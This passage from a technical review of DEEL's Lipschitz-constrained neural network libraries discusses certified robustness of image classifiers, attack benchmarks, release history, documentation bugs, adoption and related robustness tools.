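The paper responds to a common criticism, quoted from earlier work, that Lipschitz methods have "representational limitations" that keep them from harder problems. Béthune and colleagues answer that any ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing its scores by L produces a 1-Lipschitz function that ranks the classes in the same order, so it makes the same predictions and is exactly as hard to attack. The 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore limits how steep the scores can be without restricting the shape of the decision boundary.

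Their experiments, all run with deel-lip, support this. One network learned the boundary of a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could do only by memorizing the labels. With well-chosen loss settings, a small convolutional network without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

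The cited approximation theorem does not quite cover the networks deel-lip builds. It requires the absolute weights in each row to sum to at most 1 after the first layer, and deel-lip's orthogonal matrices can exceed that limit. For example, the absolute values in each row of a 45-degree rotation matrix sum to about 1.41. The experiments are therefore better evidence for deel-lip than the theorem is.

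Dividing the scores by L = 1,000 preserves accuracy, but it also divides the margins by 1,000, leaving certificates that are almost useless. The division argument therefore doesn't show that a network can be accurate and have large certified radii at the same time, and Béthune and colleagues do find a trade-off between the two.

The KR solution is at one extreme. It has the highest average certified radius, counting errors as negative, but they prove that its error rate can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap. The signed distance to the best possible decision boundary is at the other extreme. It has the highest accuracy, and its certificates equal the true distances to the boundary, but constructing it requires already knowing that boundary.

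Changing the loss settings moves a network between these extremes. A higher temperature or α favours accuracy, as does a smaller minimum margin. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks formed a frontier along which robustness fell as accuracy rose. Users therefore need to tune these settings for the robustness radius they require. Since version 1.4.0, deel-lip has included a scheduler that changes them during training.

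### The founding paper's experiments

Serrurier and colleagues compared HKR with four other methods on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to detect eyeglasses in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. The training and test sets each had 16,914 images, 38% of them with glasses. All the networks had the same layer layout but differed in their activations, pooling and weight normalization.

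One of the five methods, a Lipschitz network with ReLU, did well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but failed to train on CelebA, where the network had 15 convolutional layers. ReLU's tendency to shrink gradients is a likely reason. The table gives the accuracy of the other four methods on CelebA, in per cent. The hinge and cross-entropy columns are for Lipschitz networks with the same kinds of layers as the HKR network.

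| Attack and radius | HKR | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.07 | 98.04 | 94.51 | 97.20 |
| FGSM, 2 | 87.44 | 90.52 | 81.40 | 86.79 |
| FGSM, 5 | 64.01 | 82.96 | 43.90 | 37.70 |
| PGD, 2 | 88.75 | 81.98 | 84.17 | 88.65 |
| PGD, 5 | 69.79 | 61.35 | 48.02 | 34.90 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 2 | 88.62 | 32.14 | 79.02 | 80.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 5 | 56.44 | 13.17 | 32.81 | 29.46 |

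FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, while PGD takes many smaller ones. HKR was about two points less accurate than adversarial training on ordinary inputs but did far better under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under FGSM, adversarial training did better at both radii, by 19 points at radius 5.

This contradicts the paper's statement that HKR was the most robust "in all the situations", if that statement refers to each attack separately. The statement follows a test that combined the attacks and counted a success if any of them worked, and the paper acknowledges in the next sentence that adversarial training did better against FGSM. The attacks used 500 test images, so differences of a point or less, such as HKR's lead over the hinge loss under PGD at radius 2, mean little.

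These figures measure how many images the networks still classified correctly under particular attacks, not how many were certified. The adversarially trained network's accuracy at radius 5 was 61% under PGD but 13% under Carlini-Wagner, so PGD had missed successful changes for nearly half the images. The HKR network's 56% could also fall under a stronger attack. PGD fooled the HKR network less often than the single-step FGSM did, which suggests that PGD's settings were poor. A certified accuracy at radius 5 would count only correctly classified images with scores of at least 5 in absolute value, and no new attack could reduce it.

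Successful attacks on the adversarially trained network added barely visible noise, while those on the HKR network tended to erase the glasses from people who wore them and add marks around the eyes and nose of people who did not. Serrurier and colleagues suggest using such changes to explain predictions. They could produce similar images without running an attack, by moving the input along the gradient by twice its score.

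### What an l2 certificate leaves out

An l2 radius gives only weak protection against small changes to every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255, a common test in robustness research, produces a change with an l2 norm of 1.74. deel-lip's default radius of 0.141 is less than a tenth of that.

Many ordinary changes are much larger than this. Brightening a 128 by 128 colour image by a tenth of the full range moves it an l2 distance of 22, although a person would still recognize everything in it. Shifting or rotating an image can also move it far. Certificates of the sizes reported here do not protect against such changes, so developers have to test for them separately.

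Some small changes should alter the answer. In a scanned price, adding a decimal point made of four black pixels on white paper is a change of length 2. A network with a certified radius above 2 would provably give the same answer with or without the decimal point.

Certificates do not detect stable errors either. ProvableRobustAccuracy excludes them, but only on a labelled test set.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit numbers, which round each result to about one part in 17 million, and the errors build up over millions of operations. This should rarely matter for a radius of 0.9, but it could change the outcome of an attack right at the edge of the radius. With 16-bit numbers, which some users choose for speed, each rounding error can be as large as one part in 2,000. DEEL's formulas for the metrics don't allow for rounding, so a strict proof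 would need to subtract a bound on the total error from the margin before dividing.

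## Releases, users and comparison with other robustness tools

### Release history

DEEL published nine versions of deel-lip between June 2020 and November 2023. The table gives the most important changes from DEEL's *Releases*.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | June 2020 | First release |
| 1.1.0 | February 2021 | HKR loss for several classes; fixes to `Sequential` and `vanilla_export` |
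| 1.1.1 | May 2021 | FrobeniusDense normalizes each output separately |
| 1.3.0 | August 2022 | Metrics for certified robustness; iterations stop at a tolerance instead of after a fixed number of steps |
| 1.4.0 | January 2023 | Regularizers that encourage orthogonal weights; a scheduler for loss settings |
| 1.5.0 | November 2023 | Tools that compute singular values; more losses with a temperature |

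Version 1.1.0 fixed a bug that could give the `Sequential` container the wrong Lipschitz constant when the user set a limit other than 1. Every certificate depends on that constant, so results from 2020 may be affected. `FrobeniusDense` changed in May 2021, so the same code can build a different network before and after that date.

The regularizers in version 1.4.0 add a penalty to the loss when weights are far from orthogonal. This penalty does not guarantee orthogonality, so the regularizers cannot replace the constraint on each layer. The same version also sped up training by excluding power iteration from backpropagation by default.

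deel-lip has since fallen behind TensorFlow, which switched to Keras 3 in version 2.16, released in March 2024. A year later, DEEL warned in the repository's README that the library did not work with TensorFlow 2.16 or later, and invited users to test a Keras 3 version on a development branch. That branch had not led to a packaged release by November 2026, when PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still offered 1.5.0.

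On the PyPI page, DEEL omits the warning and still states that deel-lip supports "tensorflow versions 2.x", so a new user who installs it alongside the current TensorFlow gets incompatible packages. It is safer to stay on TensorFlow 2.15, which requires Python 3.11 or older.

The PyTorch package, deel-torchlip, is in better shape. After versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1, it moved to a 1.0 series that had reached 1.0.4 by late 2026. DEEL uploaded version 1.0.1 no earlier than April 2025 and version 1.0.4 no earlier than December 2025, based on the release dates of the Python versions used for the uploads. For a new project with no tie to Keras, deel-torchlip is the better choice.

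### Documentation

Both libraries come with tutorial notebooks that run in a browser. deel-torchlip has three, which cover Wasserstein distance, binary classification and multiclass classification. deel-lip has six in its repository, but its PyPI page leaves out the one on training an adversarially robust network.

The quick-start example for deel-torchlip fails on every image. Its convolution produces 16 channels, so the length of the flattened output is always a multiple of 16, but the next layer expects 15,544 inputs, which is not a multiple of 16. For 32×32 images, the right number is 16,384. DEEL made this mistake in the first release and had not corrected it in version 1.0.4.

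The deel-torchlip API reference omits BatchCentering, LayerCentering and LipResidual, which the README has listed since at least version 1.0.1. Someone who reads only the reference would conclude that the library has no substitute for batch normalization.

SpectralConv2d accepts settings for groups and dilation, but DEEL notes in the reference documentation that both must be 1. This rules out grouped convolutions, which process sets of channels separately and are common in efficient image networks, and dilated convolutions, which spread the kernel's weights apart to cover a larger area.

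LseHKRMulticlassLoss has a default α of 1. In torchlip's other HKR losses, that value leaves only the hinge term, so users who want the KR term are safer setting α themselves.

### Adoption

In May 2025, the GitHub repository for deel-lip, the Keras library, had 96 stars, 10 forks and four open issues. The best-known attack toolboxes have thousands of stars each.

As of 2026, Pepy, a site that counts package downloads, had recorded 45,956 downloads of DEEL's Keras package, including 325 in the previous 30 days. Many of these were probably automated. Over the latest quarter, version 1.5.0 accounted for 29% of downloads, while seven older versions had between 72 and 235 each. Few people have a reason to install version 1.0.0 six years after its release, but programs that copy or scan the whole package index download every version.

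PyPI does not display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate", partly because pip, the standard installer, keeps copies of packages and reuses them instead of downloading them again. deel-lip could therefore have many more or far fewer users than 325 downloads a month suggests. The figures also exclude anyone who has moved to the PyTorch package.

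### Studies that use the libraries

The documented users are mostly DEEL's own researchers. Béthune and colleagues' work on loss functions, for example, ran entirely on deel-lip.

Another study applies deel-lip to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. The usual training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens ("clips") any gradient above a set length, and adds random noise proportional to that length. Clipping takes extra memory and time.

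*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023), by Béthune, Boissin, Mamalet, Serrurier and others, avoids gradient clipping by bounding the gradients in advance. For a dense layer, the length of the weight gradient is the length of the layer's input times the length of the gradient that reaches its output. In a 1-Lipschitz network without bias terms, the layer's input cannot be longer than the network's input, and the gradient that reaches the layer's output cannot be longer than the steepest slope of the loss. If inputs have length at most 5 and the loss has slope at most 1, no example can produce a weight gradient longer than 5 in that layer.

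The study compared the two methods on four sets of tabular data, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Dataset | DP-SGD with clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| campaign | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| celeba | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| census | 93.3 | 92.5 |

Dropping clipping lowered performance by less than a point on three datasets, although neither method did much better than guessing on ALOI. On the campaign dataset, it lowered performance by almost eight points. The team released its method as a separate TensorFlow library, lip-dp, which depends on deel-lip and so probably has the same trouble with Keras 3.

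*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses the HKR loss for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An attacker can break this guarantee by lowering the right label's score until it drops out of the set. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the score can fall. If the ordinary method keeps every label with a score of at least 0.4, and an attack can lower a score by at most 0.1, keeping every label with a score of at least 0.3 restores the guarantee.

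The study also tried randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 with 64 noisy copies per image. For one network, the prediction sets contained all ten classes for every test image, so they always included the correct class but were uninformative. The study's Lipschitz networks use GroupSort2 and, on ImageNet, the more efficient layers behind Orthogonium. It is unclear whether any of these networks used deel-torchlip.

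deel-torchlip does appear in a study of object detection, where a network has to find objects as well as name them. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt an existing detector called SSD from Lipschitz layers. Most came from deel-torchlip, but one convolution needed dilation, so they took that layer from Orthogonium. They also kept one max-pooling layer with overlapping windows and correctly counted its Lipschitz constant as 3, which DEEL's own tables would put at 1.

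The team then trained both the original detector and the Lipschitz version on adversarial examples from Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs. Against attacks not used in training, the Lipschitz version scored up to 15 points higher on a common measure of detection accuracy.

LipSSD provides no certificates. The part of the network that predicts the boxes has no Lipschitz limit, and the detector then discards overlapping boxes, a step that is hard to cover with a proof. Detectors are usually trained from pretrained weights, but the orthogonality constraint prevented this, and Lébé and colleagues acknowledge that starting without them may reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

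*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024), a DEEL paper by Serrurier, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues, argues that the gradients of networks trained with an optimal transport loss highlight the relevant parts of an image with little noise. DEEL cites the paper as the source of SoftHKRMulticlassLoss.

Lébé works at the train manufacturer Alstom, and a co-author, Thomas Massena, works at the French railway company SNCF. Both companies are industrial partners, but this work is a research study. DEEL's pages for the libraries don't list any product in service that uses a network built with them, and there seems to be no public record of an industrial deployment elsewhere.

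### Orthogonium

Several of deel-torchlip's developers built Orthogonium, the PyTorch library that supplied LipSSD's dilated layer, and presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. Its main layer uses adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC). Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) presented this method at the main conference in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*.

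deel-torchlip has to shrink the output of its convolutions because neighbouring patches of the image share pixels. When the stride equals the kernel size, the patches do not overlap, and deel-torchlip's way of normalizing the flattened kernel is enough to make the whole convolution orthogonal. AOC builds on this special case.

To make a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2, for example, AOC combines two 2×2 convolutions. The first has a stride of 1, and an older method called BCOP makes it orthogonal. The second has a stride of 2, where deel-torchlip's method works exactly. With suitable numbers of channels, the combination is orthogonal too. AOC merges the two kernels into a single 3×3 kernel, so the network runs one ordinary PyTorch convolution and needs no correction factor.

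AOC also supports grouped and dilated convolutions, as well as transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image. On ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, Boissin and colleagues found that training took at most 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions, and they put the usual slowdown at about 10%. The layer builds its kernel once per batch, whatever the batch size, so the slowdown should be larger for users whose memory allows only small batches. After training, users can copy the kernel into a standard layer, which removes the slowdown.

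Orthogonium's developers prove the layers correct and also test them numerically. For 8×8 images, they write out the full matrix of each convolution and compute its singular values directly, then use these exact values to check faster methods that also work on large images. For activations and residual blocks, they compute the Jacobian at random inputs, which is how they found the error in the Householder activation.

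The tests accept errors of 0.0001 to 0.005 in the singular values, depending on the method. If the largest singular value in each of ten layers were too large by 0.005, the network's Lipschitz constant could rise to 1.05. That is less than the 1.16 that deel-torchlip's convolution formula could allow in a four-layer example, but a strict certificate should still account for it.

The workshop paper lists the Adaptive-SOC layer, which builds a convolution from a matrix exponential, as exactly orthogonal, but Boissin and colleagues write in the online documentation that it still needs testing "to ensure exact orthogonality".

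In the notes to version 0.0.4, Boissin and colleagues say the library as a whole is at "a very early stage" and warn that a later version may fail to load saved networks. They advise users to export a trained network's convolutions to ordinary PyTorch layers before releasing it. They also accept that some of their faster implementations may give lower certified accuracy than the original papers.

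deel-torchlip still has things to offer beside Orthogonium. Its interface has passed version 1.0, its tutorials take a user from training to certificates, and its pooling layers and HKR losses are ready to use. The team has not named Orthogonium as its successor, and the upload of deel-torchlip 1.0.4 came at least four months after the workshop. LipSSD treats the two as complementary, which seems the sensible approach for now: Orthogonium for convolutions, especially with strides or groups, and deel-torchlip for the rest.

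### Other kinds of robustness tools

Several better-known tools also deal with adversarial examples, but they answer different questions.

| Tools | Question | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Attack toolboxes, such as Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Can a known attack fool this network? | A successful attack, or none found |
| Verifiers, such as auto_LiRPA and alpha-beta-CROWN | Can any change up to this size alter this prediction? | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time available |
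| Randomized smoothing | How large a change can a majority vote over noisy copies withstand? | A radius that holds with a chosen probability |
| Lipschitz layers, such as DEEL's | How can a developer build a network that comes with certificates? | A radius for every prediction, at almost no extra cost |

Attack toolboxes complement Lipschitz networks because a successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, while a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the network's code or the certificate contains a mistake.

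Verifiers suit developers who cannot retrain their network. auto_LiRPA encloses each layer's possible outputs between linear bounds and propagates these through the network. alpha-beta-CROWN tightens such bounds and, where they are inconclusive, splits the problem into smaller cases. A user could also export a small DEEL network to ordinary layers and pass it to a verifier that supports its activations. The verifier might prove a larger radius than the margin gives, since its bounds are computed around one input, while the margin relies on a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs.

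The closest alternatives to DEEL's layers are other Lipschitz layers. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale each column of the weight matrix by a factor computed directly from the weights, with no iteration. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), AOL divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3, which gives singular values of 1 and 0.41. The largest singular value meets the Lipschitz limit of 1, but the smaller one is well below 1, and Björck orthonormalization would raise it towards 1.

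Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) produces an orthogonal layer by taking the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative. An SLL layer is a whole residual block, including its activation, that is 1-Lipschitz by design. Sandwich layers constrain neighbouring layers jointly, which can give a tighter bound than constraining each layer separately. Orthogonium has versions of AOL, SOC and SLL, so a user can switch between them by changing a line or two of code. Its sandwich layer was unfinished when the workshop paper came out.

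### The best certified accuracy

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, which deel-lip reports as ProvableRobustAccuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, reported the leading results for Lipschitz networks in early 2026, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any earlier Lipschitz method. On ImageNet, its networks of one to two billion parameters improved on earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at a radius of 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each value by about two thirds of a step on the 256-level scale.

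These results do not depend on the DEEL libraries, and LipNeXt drops two techniques that DEEL's image networks rely on. One is recomputing the orthogonal weights from unconstrained ones. Björck orthonormalization takes two matrix multiplications per step, so a DEEL layer can need up to 30 multiplications each time the network runs in training. LipNeXt instead keeps its matrices orthogonal and rotates them slightly at each update, which adds at most five multiplications. Small errors build up, so the training program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

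The other is convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, leaves the others in place and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix. Earlier Lipschitz systems mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer and improved little when made larger, while LipNeXt kept improving with size.

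A DEEL user can start from deel-lip's default radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), a standard choice for CIFAR-10, to compare a network with published results. The radius must refer to the original pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Many training programs first divide the pixels by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, distances become four times as large, so a certified radius of 0.5 on the rescaled image is only 0.125 on the original, which is below the required 0.141.
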